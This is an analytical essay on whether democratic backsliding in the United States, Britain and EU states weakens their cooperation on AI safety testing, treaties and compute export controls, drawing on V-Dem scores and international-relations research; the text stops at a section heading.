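# How democratic backsliding affects cooperation on AI among the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

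## Democratic backsliding and the kinds of AI cooperation it could affect

Democratic backsliding occurs when an elected government gradually weakens elections, civil liberties or checks on the executive. Political scientists have long studied it in countries such as Hungary, Turkey and India. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many of them have applied the term to the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. In March 2026 the V-Dem Institute, a centre at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that measures democracy worldwide, listed the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy as countries in democratic decline.

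Since 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have tried to work together on AI, with mixed success. Whether democratic backsliding makes this harder is disputed. One view is that a leader who faces few checks at home cannot make credible promises to other countries. Some scholars argue instead that states cooperate when power and interest lead them to, whatever their institutions. Others attribute the current friction to nationalism and regulatory disputes, both of which can thrive in a healthy democracy.

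### What counts as backsliding

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey, use "autocratization" for any movement away from democracy and reserve "backsliding" for movement that starts in a democracy. Backsliding need not end in autocracy. When it does, they speak of democratic breakdown. They sort countries into four categories:

- **Closed autocracy:** the country holds no multiparty elections for the executive.
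- **Electoral autocracy:** multiparty elections take place, but they are not free or fair enough to count as democratic.
- **Electoral democracy:** elections are free and fair, and people can speak and organise.
- **Liberal democracy:** courts and a legislature also constrain the executive, and the law protects civil liberties and treats people equally.

In democratic backsliding, an incumbent uses the powers of office to gradually weaken whatever might limit those powers. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo called this "executive aggrandizement." It happens within a democracy's institutions, unlike a coup, which comes from outside them and usually takes a day. Each step may look like ordinary politics, which is a large part of why people argue about whether backsliding is happening.

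Democratic backsliding occurs only when a government weakens the courts, legislature, press or elections that could stop or replace it. A new administration that leaves a treaty, cuts a regulator's budget or scraps its predecessor's AI policy is not backsliding by doing so, because it is using the power that voters gave it. A change of government can even reverse backsliding. Nord and colleagues date Poland's recovery from the 2023 election that brought Donald Tusk's coalition to power.

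Populism and nationalism are harder to separate from backsliding. Populism is a way of doing politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, and nationalism puts the nation's interests and identity first. A government can be populist or nationalist without weakening its courts. Nord and colleagues find that nationalist, far-right parties and leaders have driven much of the current wave of backsliding, but their cases also include Mexico under a left-wing party, Greece under a centre-right prime minister, and Peru, where the legislature amassed power. The overlap makes it harder to explain why an AI agreement failed when a nationalist government is also weakening its courts, because nationalism and backsliding are both possible causes.

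### How V-Dem arrives at a score

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) publishes a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. The index combines an electoral score (suffrage, clean elections, elected officials, and freedom of association and expression) with a liberal score (legislative and judicial limits on the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law).

Most of the raw material is expert judgement. Researchers who know a country answer detailed questions about it, many on a scale from 0 to 4: would the legislature, for instance, investigate the executive if it broke the law? V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each indicator. A statistical model then combines their answers, allows for the fact that some people mark more strictly than others, and produces a best estimate with a range around it. V-Dem's codebook gives the rule for the last step. With E for the electoral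 score and L for the liberal one,

LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

Half the weight in the overall score is on the product of E and L, so strong courts cannot fully make up for bad elections, or vice versa. The American figures for 2025 were E = 0.74 and L = 0.75, which give an overall score of 0.57.

A year earlier the United States had scored 0.75. The 24% fall took it from 20th to 51st among 179 countries, and Nord and colleagues reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy, the first time in over 50 years that it had lost the higher status. V-Dem counts only 36 larger one-year drops among 25,464 annual country scores going back to 1789. The rank deserves less attention than it gets, because V-Dem's range for the American score runs from 0.51 to 0.62, a band that includes the best estimates for every country ranked from 42nd to 63rd. The fall is much more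 certain, since even the top of the range is well below 0.75.

The steepest decline was in legislative constraints on the executive, where the score fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in more than a century. On a 0-to-4 scale, experts' rating of whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and their rating of oversight by bodies other than the legislature fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues note that Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them minor. They add that the administration cancelled or redirected money Congress had approved and dismissed inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, at 17 or more agencies. The score for freedom of expression fell nearly as far, from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

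The election scores stayed the same because experts rate elections only in the years they are held, and the 2025 figure is still based on the 2024 vote.

The British case looks different. The United Kingdom's score fell from 0.80 in 2020 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.69 in 2025, under both Conservative and Labour governments. Nord and colleagues attribute the fall largely to declines in freedom of expression and the media, which are at their lowest level in decades. Limits on the executive remain strong, and the country scores 0.90 on the liberal half of the index, which covers checks and legal protections. If the United States had that liberal score and kept its own electoral score, the formula would give it an overall score of 0.66, so the liberal half accounts for most of the gap between the two countries.

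Seven EU members are on the list of countries in decline, and four of them (Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia and Croatia) are new to it. A country joins the list when small yearly falls in its score on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1. This can take many years, as in Croatia, where the count starts in 2012. Slovakia declined faster. Nord and colleagues describe how Robert Fico's government took direct control of law enforcement in 2024, closed the special prosecutor's office and gained effective control of the public broadcasters.

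| Country | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | Electoral score | Liberal score | V-Dem category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.90 | Electoral democracy, near the upper line |
| Italy | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.87 | Liberal democracy, near the lower line |
| Slovenia | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 | Electoral democracy |
| Croatia | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 | Electoral democracy |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 | Electoral democracy, near the upper line |
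| Slovakia | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.76 | Electoral democracy |
| Greece | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Electoral democracy |
| Romania | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Electoral democracy |
| Hungary | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.67 | Electoral autocracy |

Italy scores below Britain but has the higher label, which is a good reason not to rely on the labels. The EU also has no single democratic status. Denmark has the highest score in the world at 0.88, France scores 0.80, Germany scores 0.78, and Poland scores 0.64 and is improving.

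### How far to trust the ratings

Other organisations also report a decline in American democracy, but they disagree about its size. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* compares three of them. Freedom House, a Washington think-tank that rates political rights and civil liberties, lowered the United States from 84 to 81 out of 100 in 2025 but still counts it as free. The Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. Both declines are much smaller than the 24% fall in V-Dem's index. Bright Line Watch, which surveys more than 500 scholars in the United States, is closer to V-Dem. Its respondents placed the country nearly midway between liberal democracy and dictatorship, according to Connecticut Public's *Trump is dismantling democracy at 'unprecedented' speed, global report finds* (2026). The results presumably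 differ partly because the indexes measure different things. V-Dem's gives a great deal of weight to whether the legislature and courts restrain the executive, which is where experts saw the most change.

Four of V-Dem's own five principal investigators added a commentary to the 2026 report that defended the data but objected to some of the ways Nord and colleagues used it. They called the lines between regime categories arbitrary and some of the language inflated, and they noted that 175 of the 179 countries showed no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025. They did not dispute the report's account of the United States, whose fall they described as the big story of the year.

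A more basic objection is that expert ratings of democracy may have fallen because years of alarming news changed how the experts judge it. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that indicators requiring little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed hardly any global decline over the previous decade. They allowed that democracy might be declining in ways that only judgement can detect, but did not think the existing evidence established this.

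Carl Henrik Knutsen, one of the four dissenting investigators, replied with colleagues the same year. They argued that such counts cover only a narrow part of democracy and miss the methods that today's leaders tend to prefer, such as pressuring broadcasters. They also found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had grown harsher over time.

General pessimism among experts does not seem to explain the decline in the United States' scores in 2025, because it should have lowered the scores of every country on every indicator. Almost all countries' scores stayed about the same, and the US score for freedom of association barely moved. The experts could still be biased about the United States in particular. Most of V-Dem's experts hold doctorates, and the administration has spent much of its term in conflict with universities, where many academics work. But some of the evidence does not depend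 on expert judgment, such as counts of executive orders, statutes and dismissed inspectors general. It seems safe to say that executive constraints in the United States weakened markedly in 2025, but the exact size of the decline is much less certain.

The White House rejects the rating. Its spokeswoman Olivia Wales called V-Dem's finding "a ridiculous claim made by an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization", and described Trump as a champion of freedom and the most transparent and accessible president ever. Trump had told reporters in August 2025, "I'm not a dictator." The remarks Connecticut Public reported did not address congressional oversight, where the score fell furthest. A better argument for the administration came from one of its critics, John Carey, a co-director of Bright Line Watch. He noted that the Supreme Court had ruled against Trump on tariffs in February 2026, which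 suggested to him that Trump had not fully captured the courts. Nord and colleagues found the ruling less reassuring, because Trump responded with a new 10% global tariff under a different law.

### What the elections of 2026 changed

The president's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026). Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Staffan Lindberg, the V-Dem Institute's founding director, had called these midterms a critical test of American elections, and the first signs are good. Van Green found that nearly all voters who backed Democrats, and 81% of those who backed Republicans, were confident that their own vote had been counted accurately (*Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*,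 2026). A loss this heavy for an incumbent party also counts in a country's favour on the sort of measure that Little and Meng prefer.

The midterm result could also raise the part of the V-Dem index that fell most. CBS News reported in *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* that a Democratic majority sets up a clash with the administration over oversight. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) describes a survey in which eight in ten Americans expected Trump to fail to get his programmes passed over the next few years. None of this has happened yet, as the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. V-Dem scores each country as of 31 December, so its 2026 figure will reflect the conduct of the midterms but not how the new majority uses its powers. Friction has continued in the meantime, and CBS News reported in *2026 midterm election live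 updates as Trump orders DOJ probe* that Trump had ordered a Justice Department probe over impeachment threats.

Hungary's score is also out of date. V-Dem has classed the country as an electoral autocracy since 2018, after Viktor Orbán's government removed checks on the executive and restricted the press. The score of 0.32 describes Hungary at the end of 2025, before the April 2026 election, in which Orbán faced his first real challenge in a decade and a half. Any judgement about Hungary as an EU partner today has to start from that vote and what followed.

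Foreign governments can learn little from past cases about where a backsliding country will end up. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the episodes of autocratization in the current wave, often around the first election after the slide began, but that 15 of the 28 democracies they now list as autocratizing have broken down. Reversal also takes time. Poland's democracy score was still below its 2015 level two years into the country's recovery.

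### Three kinds of cooperation on AI

A partner's domestic politics may matter a good deal for one kind of AI cooperation and hardly at all for another, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

**Safety testing and standards.** Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) for dangerous abilities. These include finding and exploiting software flaws and guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. The two institutes also try to agree on methods so that their results are comparable. Most of the models come from American companies, so AISI needs those companies to give it access, preferably before release, and needs the US government at least not to object. The companies and the US government need to know that AISI will not leak what it learns. Each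 side also has to believe that the other's published findings match its tests and that no politician has suppressed an unwelcome result.

**Treaties and forums** range from binding agreements, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, to summits that produce non-binding declarations. A treaty partner must ratify the text, write it into domestic law and go on applying it after the government that signed it has left office. Members of a forum need only attend, share information and refrain from using their seats to block everyone else. The EU is a special case because its members adopt common rules and rely on one another's national authorities and courts to enforce them.

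**Compute governance.** States can influence AI development by controlling advanced chips, data centres and cloud services. Their main tool is export controls, which are limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad or giving foreigners access to them. No country controls the whole supply chain. American firms design most of the advanced chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch one builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Buyers have to trust the seller to keep selling and not to threaten a cut-off to win an unrelated dispute, while sellers have to trust the buyer to keep the chips, and remote access to them, away from third countries.

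| Kind of cooperation | What a state must trust its partner to do | How easily an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and standards | Give access, keep secrets, report results honestly | Poorly: another tester can repeat a test, but only with access to the model |
| Treaties and forums | Ratify, apply the rules at home, stay in after an election | Fairly well for laws and withdrawals, less well for daily enforcement |
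| Compute governance | Keep supplying, enforce export controls, not use dependence as leverage | Fairly well for large data centres, less well for smuggled chips and cloud access |

Credible commitment and executive constraints are two of four ideas from political science that recur in arguments about how democratic backsliding affects AI cooperation. A credible commitment is a promise that others expect a state to keep because breaking it would be difficult or damaging to the state. A promise that Congress has written into law is more credible than one in an executive order, which a president can revoke alone. Executive constraints are the powers of legislatures, courts and independent agencies to block or reverse what a leader does. These constraints can make a promise harder to break, but they can also stop a leader from making it.

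Audience costs are the domestic political penalties a leader faces for breaking a public commitment, such as lost votes or a party revolt. They depend on people at home finding out about the breach, caring about it and being able to punish the leader. A free press helps people find out, and fair elections let them punish the leader. It is less certain that they would care about a breach involving AI. Few voters anywhere would notice if their government stopped sharing test results with an ally, so the audience costs of breaking many AI promises may be low even in a healthy democracy.

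Verification means checking that a partner is doing what it agreed to do. The better it works, the less a country has to rely on its partner's institutions. Some AI commitments are easier to verify than others. A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and because it draws as much power as a town, and inspectors could count the chips inside. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can be hard to detect because a thief can copy the file without removing the original. A minister's quiet instruction to soften a test report may leave no trace that a foreign government could find.

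## The case that backsliding makes states worse partners on AI

The idea that democracies keep their word better than other states grew out of research on war. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders, each of whom decides from moment to moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, or punishment by the domestic audience, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. Military strength and the value of the prize have no direct effect in the model once a crisis has started, because both sides could observe them beforehand. The side whose domestic audience can punish a retreat more severely is always less likely to back down, which led Fearon to suggest that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian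 states.

Later scholars applied Fearon's reasoning about threats to promises. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) argues that citizens want their country to be known for keeping agreements. If a leader breaks one, citizens can repair some of the damage by choosing a new leader whom foreigners have less reason to distrust, and they may want to do this even if they gained from the breach. Citizens can remove a leader much more easily and safely in a democracy than in a dictatorship, so a democratic leader has more to fear from breaking a promise.

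Legislatures can make promises credible too, as Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). A legislature usually has to pass the laws and approve the funding that put an international agreement into effect. Martin found that attempts to use American food aid for long-term commitments had failed without congressional support. Denmark's parliament takes part in EU negotiations early, and countries whose parliaments do this implement far more of what they agree to. The political scientists Leslie Alm and Ross Burkhart, who reviewed the book when it came out, admired its case histories more than its statistics and noted that Martin had relied mostly on other researchers' data.

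Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) added that outsiders can observe democracies more easily than other states, and that democracies keep their obligations when power changes hands. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines these arguments to suggest that other states should be more willing to deal with a government when several centres of power hold it to its commitments.

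Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states honoured about 75% of their alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944. States were more likely to break their commitments if they were nondemocratic, were major powers, or had changed in power or in how they made policy since signing. The finding about policymaking is the most relevant to backsliding, since a country can change how it makes decisions a great deal while remaining a democracy. But a recovering democracy is also changing how it makes decisions, which may unsettle its partners too.

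Most of this work compares democracies with other states, and a backsliding democracy falls somewhere in between. Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, help address this by treating the constraints on leaders as changeable. A country's institutions limit its leader, but the leader can loosen those limits, and some democratic leaders end up about as free as some autocrats. Goldgeier and Saunders, in *The Unconstrained Presidency*, made a similar case about the United States during Trump's first term, when he withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. They argued that the checks on presidents had eroded long before Trump. Drezner and Saunders (2026), in *Trump's Year of Anarchy*, linked an unconstrained presidency to the end of American primacy.

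Five mechanisms could carry this argument over to AI. They differ in which institution has to weaken and in which kind of cooperation suffers.

### Promises become easier to reverse

Congress can make a promise hard to break by writing it into law, approving money for it several years ahead or giving companies rights that courts will enforce. Backsliding can make such promises easier to break even if the law doesn't change. If a president cancels spending that Congress has approved and faces no consequences, other governments have little reason to trust the next multi-year budget.

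Suppose Congress gave CAISI five years of funding to test frontier models jointly with Britain's AISI. If a president needed a majority in Congress to end the project, AISI could hire specialists to complement the American team and drop work that the Americans did better. But if the president could withhold the money without Congress's approval, the statute would give AISI little assurance that the project would last, and AISI would be unwise to drop any of its work.

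This mechanism matters less for AI than for trade or defence, because governments have put few of their AI promises into law. The American and British institutes began their partnership with a memorandum of understanding. Joe Biden's main policy on AI safety was an executive order, which Trump revoked on the first day of his second term. The Senate had ratified none of the three agreements that Goldgeier and Saunders mention. A weaker Congress makes promises like these only slightly easier to break, because they were easy to break already. The greater loss is that a government not bound by its own statutes cannot offer a firmer commitment when a partner asks for one.

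Checks on a leader can also harm cooperation. If a legislature refuses to pass the law that an agreement requires, the country may stay in breach for years, even if its leader is keen to comply.

No EU member can repeal the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, by itself. A government that wanted to escape the law would probably stop enforcing it, and the other members would have to detect this.

### Breaches become harder to discover

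Governments learn a lot about each other from what people inside the other country disclose, such as an auditor's critical report or an official's comments to a journalist. When a government dismisses its inspectors, puts pressure on broadcasters or stops protecting whistleblowers, fewer of these disclosures appear, and they appear later. Leaders can then expect less political punishment for breaking an agreement, which gives them less reason to comply.

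An honest government also suffers, because it can no longer prove that it is honest. A foreign ministry that sees no press reports of a breach cannot easily tell whether there was no breach or the press was afraid to report one.

Suppose a CAISI tester finds that a popular American model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and a political appointee orders the tester to leave this out of the report. In a healthy democracy, the tester could go to an inspector general, a congressional committee or a reporter, and AISI might hear of it within weeks. If none of those routes were safe, AISI might learn of the problem only by testing the model itself, if the company gave it access.

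The effect should be much smaller for large data centres than for test results and the daily enforcement of rules. Large data centres are hard to hide even where the local press is weak, while evidence about tests and enforcement is mostly in internal files and emails.

This mechanism is also the most relevant to Britain, where V-Dem's experts judged that free expression had declined but limits on the executive had not weakened. If they are right, Parliament and the courts can hold ministers to a promise about as well as before, but Washington and Brussels are slightly less likely to learn of a broken one through the press.

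### Expert agencies lose staff and credibility

A testing institute is useful to a foreign partner if its staff can find out what a model can do and if outsiders believe what they publish. Political appointments threaten both. Few people know how to get a model to reveal dangerous abilities when it has been trained to refuse, and most of them could earn far more at an AI company. If a government chooses staff for their loyalty, the people with the best offers elsewhere are likely to leave first. Those who remain learn which findings cause trouble, and eventually a foreign reader cannot tell whether a reassuring report means that the model is safe or that its author left out unwelcome findings.

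AISI would then have to repeat American tests that it could once have relied on, even those reported honestly, because it could not tell which reports were honest. A government can hire new testers in a year or two if it is willing to pay them, but it would probably take longer to persuade foreigners that nobody was editing the testers' reports.

RUSI's *Trump's Foreign Policy After Year One*, a commentary from a London defence think-tank, describes this happening to American diplomacy and intelligence. It reports that the administration chose senior national security staff partly for personal loyalty, that scores of experienced officers were fired, removed or forced to retire, and that the State Department recalled two dozen ambassadors at the end of 2025. It also says that officials discussed the bombing of the Houthis in Yemen in an unclassified group chat, which became public. None of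 this involved AI testers, but a company deciding whether to let a government examine an unreleased model would want to know how that government handles secrets.

The Trump administration made an ordinary policy choice when it renamed CAISI and changed its emphasis. Altering test results or firing people for reporting them would be a different matter.

Backsliding in one EU country can also affect the others, because much of the AI Act depends on national authorities and products move freely across the single market. If one government filled its authority with loyalists who went easy on a favoured company, people in the other 26 countries would use that company's products too.

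### Leaders trade security for short-term gains

Security measures such as export controls cost some companies money now, while the benefits are uncertain and go to everyone, including foreigners. Leaders who need broad support have some reason to adopt them anyway. Fairley and colleagues note that autocratic leaders concentrate on satisfying a much narrower group. If backsliding reduces the number of people a leader has to please, the leader will be more tempted to trade a security measure for money, favours or a concession on something else.

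Goddard and Newman (2025), in *Further Back to the Future*, argue that Trump treats international politics somewhat as the royal houses of early modern Europe did. The main actors in such a system are small cliques of relatives, loyalists and wealthy allies around one ruler, who hands out cooperation and protection as private favours in return for tribute. In the administration's tariff talks, for instance, a country that failed to reach a deal faced a higher tariff rather than a return to ordinary trade rules, so it had a reason to offer something. Goddard and Newman mention the luxury jet that Qatar's royal family gave Trump, and a $1.5 billion Trump Organization development in Vietnam that reportedly skipped the usual permits. The White House has denied that Trump governs for personal gain.

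Their account also includes an AI case, in which Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from certain sales in exchange for more access to the Chinese market. Export controls work only if several countries maintain them at the same time. The Netherlands stops ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, from selling them to China. If Washington will relax its own restrictions for a share of the proceeds, the Dutch government may reasonably wonder what ASML's lost sales achieve.

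The Nvidia deal only partly fits the mechanism. The money was to go to the government, not to Trump or his family, and Trump defended the arrangement by saying that the chip was obsolete and the country deserved a cut. Governments with strong legislatures also bargain over export licences. The deal is connected to backsliding because the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and Congress might have been expected to ask what authority allowed the executive to collect such a payment. A more assertive Congress would have made the deal harder to strike, though perhaps not impossible.

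*The Trump Doctrine* (Vinjamuri, 2026) describes how the administration does the same outside AI, using security assistance to press partners into favourable economic deals. European governments that rely on American chips and cloud services could face similar pressure.

### Partners fear how a less constrained government would use what they share

The mechanisms so far all involve a partner that breaks a promise or might break one. But a partner can keep every promise and still use AI in ways the other side would never have agreed to support. A model that sorts tax records can also sort the private messages of opposition politicians. When a democracy shares such a tool, it usually relies on the recipient's courts, legislature and press to prevent this kind of abuse. As those institutions weaken, the supplier has to worry that it is helping to make such abuse possible.

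AISI's methods for finding software flaws with AI, for example, help a government repair its own systems, but they would also help its spies break into a journalist's phone. AISI might share everything with a trusted ally, but share only its conclusions with an ally whose government is less constrained, or insist on conditions that the ally finds insulting. Similarly, a European cloud company might rent computing power to a hospital network in a backsliding state but hesitate over a contract with that state's interior ministry.

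Buyers also fear sellers. A European ministry that uses an American cloud service depends on American courts to stop the White House from ordering the provider to cut off the service or hand over the ministry's data. Goddard and Newman point out that Trump has asserted a claim to Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom, and has called Canada's prime minister a "governor". A country treated this way has to consider whether the United States might use its dependence on American suppliers against it.

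Some of this fear has little to do with backsliding, since a president with a strong Congress could also want Greenland. But checks at home reassure foreigners most when the leader's intentions worry them, so partners should be alarmed by the combination of an aggressive leader and weak checks.

### How much trust an agreement needs

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these mechanisms fit together. Suppose that an agreement with the United States is worth b = 3 to Britain if both sides comply. If Britain complies and the United States does not, Britain loses c = 6, perhaps because it has shared secrets or closed a programme of its own. Staying out is worth 0. If the United States complies with probability p, the expected value of signing is

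EV = p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(b + c), which here is two-thirds. The agreement is worth 1.65 at p = 0.85 and −0.6 at p = 0.6. In the second case Britain should stay out, even though the United States would still keep its word more often than not.

The result depends on betrayal being worse than having no agreement. That is plausible, and *International reputation and alliance portfolios* makes the same point about military alliances, where an unreliable ally may leave a state more vulnerable than it would be alone.

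Early detection can make the agreement worth signing. If Britain could discover a breach quickly enough to cut its loss from 6 to 2, the agreement would be worth 1.0 at p = 0.6, and Britain would gain from signing as long as p was above 0.4.

Backsliding lowers p when it makes agreements easier to reverse or lets a leader make side deals. A weaker press raises c because breaches go unnoticed for longer. A politicized testing agency lowers b because its results are less useful, and fear of misuse can lower b as well. If p stays at 0.85 but b falls to 2 and c rises to 9, the agreement is worth only 0.35. Backsliding could therefore destroy most of an agreement's value to Britain even if the United States is no more likely to break it.

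Nobody can measure p for a real AI agreement, and a democracy score is no substitute. The American score fell by 0.18 in 2025, but that does not mean the United States became 18 percentage points less likely to keep a promise. The calculation also covers only one decision, whereas Britain and the United States deal with each other constantly, and the prospect of future cooperation gives even an unconstrained leader some reason to comply.

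### Do democracies keep promises because they make cautious ones?

Chiba and colleagues raise a difficulty for this line of argument. If democratic leaders face severe consequences for breaking promises, they should be careful about which ones they make. Their good record may then be due as much to making promises that are easy to keep as to being reliable.

To test this, they examined 536 military alliances from 1815 to 2003. Some alliances oblige members to fight for one another, while others only oblige them to consult in a crisis. The 1912 understanding between Britain and France was of the second sort, since the two armies made joint plans but each government stayed free to keep out of a war. Chiba and colleagues estimated the chance that an alliance would require nothing more than consultation, holding constant how similar the members' interests were, how threatened they felt, how many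 of them there were and whether any was at war:

| Share of founding members that were democracies | Estimated chance that the alliance required only consultation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.35 |
| All | 0.55 |

Democracies that did promise to fight were more likely to specify the conditions under which they would have to. The United States, for example, limited its duty to fight under the 1954 Southeast Asian treaty to cases of communist aggression, so that it would not have to defend Pakistan against India. The evidence that democracies set such conditions is somewhat weaker, partly because few defence pacts consist only of democracies.

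Scholars have disagreed about whether democracies are reliable allies. Leeds counted only wars in which the treaty required a state to act, and found democracies more reliable. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch looked at whether members of defence pacts joined any war an ally was fighting, and found democracies less reliable. Both results could come from the same behaviour if democracies write narrower promises.

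A democracy that has kept its past promises may never have signed an AI agreement as demanding as a promise to stop training a model above some level of danger. Its record therefore does not show that its institutions would hold it to such an agreement. Democracies may well prefer a much easier promise, to consult one another before a risky release.

But the finding also supports the view it complicates, because leaders would have no reason to word their promises so carefully if they could break them without consequence. Chiba and colleagues conclude that states tend to join agreements they expect to comply with, that the agreements then constrain them, and that states are more selective when the constraint is stronger. Leaders should therefore become less careful as constraints weaken, and might sign sweeping AI declarations that a more cautious government would have spent months narrowing.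 Chiba and colleagues point to something similar in human rights law, where some governments readily sign treaties and then violate them egregiously, while the United States has hesitated over treaties it already complies with.

A partner should therefore consider when a promise was made. A narrow commitment made before the checks on a leader weakened probably reflects a serious judgement that the country could keep it, while a broad new promise from an unconstrained leader is weaker evidence of such a judgement.

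### More volatile cooperation

If the argument is right, backsliding states should reverse more of their AI commitments, and more of those reversals should come between elections. Countries with strong checks mostly change course after an election, but where checks are weak, a leader who has a change of mind or receives a better offer can reverse a commitment at any time.

Backsliding is also likely to make more agreements rest on executive discretion. A leader who dominates the legislature has little reason to consult it, and partners have less reason to insist on a statute that may not bind anyone. Governments would then rely more on personal appeals to leaders. Goddard and Newman already see this in the European leaders who hurried to Washington in August 2025 to influence Trump on Ukraine.

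Partners should hedge, for instance by training their own testers, buying chips from more than one supplier or working more closely with other middle powers. The same illustrative numbers show when this makes sense. Suppose that Britain could pay 0.8 for a hedge that cut its loss from betrayal from 6 to 2:

| Chance that the partner complies | Sign without a hedge | Sign with a hedge | Stay out |
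|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −1.50 | −0.30 | 0 |

Britain should trust a partner who is more than 80% likely to comply and avoid one who is less than 56% likely to. Between those figures, it should sign the agreement but hedge. A moderate loss of trust would therefore leave the agreement in place but add the expense of hedging, and this damage would not show up in a count of agreements.

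Some cooperation may even increase. A leader who does not need anyone's permission can make a deal quickly, including one that a suspicious legislature would have blocked. Goddard and Newman observe that the Trump administration has pursued deals with Russia and China while putting pressure on Canada and Denmark. They also expect trouble when leaders change, because agreements between rulers depend on the individuals who made them. Suppose that one American party wanted to share 80% of its test results with allies and the other wanted to share 20%. If each needed some of the other's votes, the figure might stay between 40% and 60%. If neither did, it would jump between 80% and 20% whenever power changed hands. The average could be 50% in both cases, but AISI could plan only around the steadier figure.

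The argument can be tested after the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the argument is right and Congress defends its spending decisions and investigates the executive, allies should start to trust American statutes on AI more than executive orders. If Congress does both and allies still treat the two alike, their distrust probably has some other source.

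## The case that power and shared interests matter more than regime type

The United States and Britain sent Stalin's Soviet Union tanks, aircraft and food during the Second World War because all three governments wanted to defeat Germany. The partnership ended soon after they won, although none of the three had changed its system of government. Realists, the scholars of international relations who put power and security first, consider this normal. They expect states to cooperate when they face a common threat or can both gain, and to stop when the threat fades or one finds a better option. If they are right, weakening or strengthening Congress should have little effect on AI cooperation.

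### A common enemy or common institutions?

Joanne Gowa's *Ballots and Bullets* (1999) applied this reasoning to the finding that democracies rarely fight one another. Gowa, a political scientist at Princeton, found that before 1914, pairs of democracies got into military disputes at least as often as other pairs of states. They were clearly more peaceful towards each other only after 1945. Because democratic institutions existed in both periods, Gowa attributed the change to the Cold War. Most democracies now feared the Soviet Union and many relied on American protection, which gave them strong reasons to form alliances and settle their quarrels.

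Critics replied that there were too few democracies before 1914 to support firm conclusions. NATO and the EU also outlived the Soviet Union and took in new members, which is hard to explain if cooperation depends on a common enemy. Other shared interests, such as trade or a lingering fear of Russia, could explain it, but such interests are easier to identify afterwards than to predict.

Gowa studied military disputes, so her work applies to AI only indirectly. Still, Western governments learned to share intelligence and restrict exports together when they had both similar institutions and a common enemy, so their record from those years can't easily show which mattered more.

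### Why elections can make promises less reliable

Democracies' alliances tend to last longer than other states' alliances, and many scholars took this as a sign that democracies are reliable allies. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argued that this longevity shows only how much democracies gain from written promises. A democracy's informal assurance is worth little if the next government may not honor it, so a treaty adds a lot. They called democracies "most improved" by formal commitments, which does not mean that democracies are the best at keeping them.

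They gave two reasons why a democracy's promises might be weak. First, different parties' supporters gain from different policies, so a new government often inherits commitments that mainly benefit another party's voters. Second, most people don't have time to follow foreign policy, which lets small, well-organised groups obtain a commitment unnoticed. When the commitment falls due and requires spending or leads to deaths, everyone else notices and may object.

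Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore judged reliability by whether states joined their allies' wars, rather than by how many alliances they had or how long these lasted. Democracies did worse on this test, which was broader than Leeds's.

The two reasons fit AI policy fairly well, even if the war statistics remain in dispute. The first applies to Biden's executive order on AI, which ended because of a free election, not backsliding. The second could apply to an agreement to test models before release. A few officials and researchers might negotiate it while the public pays little attention, and companies and their customers might then object the first time it delays a popular product.

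If changes of government make a country unreliable, a government that tilts elections in its own favour could become a steadier partner, at least while it supports the agreement. That possibility complicates the argument about credible commitment.

### Promises that nobody tests

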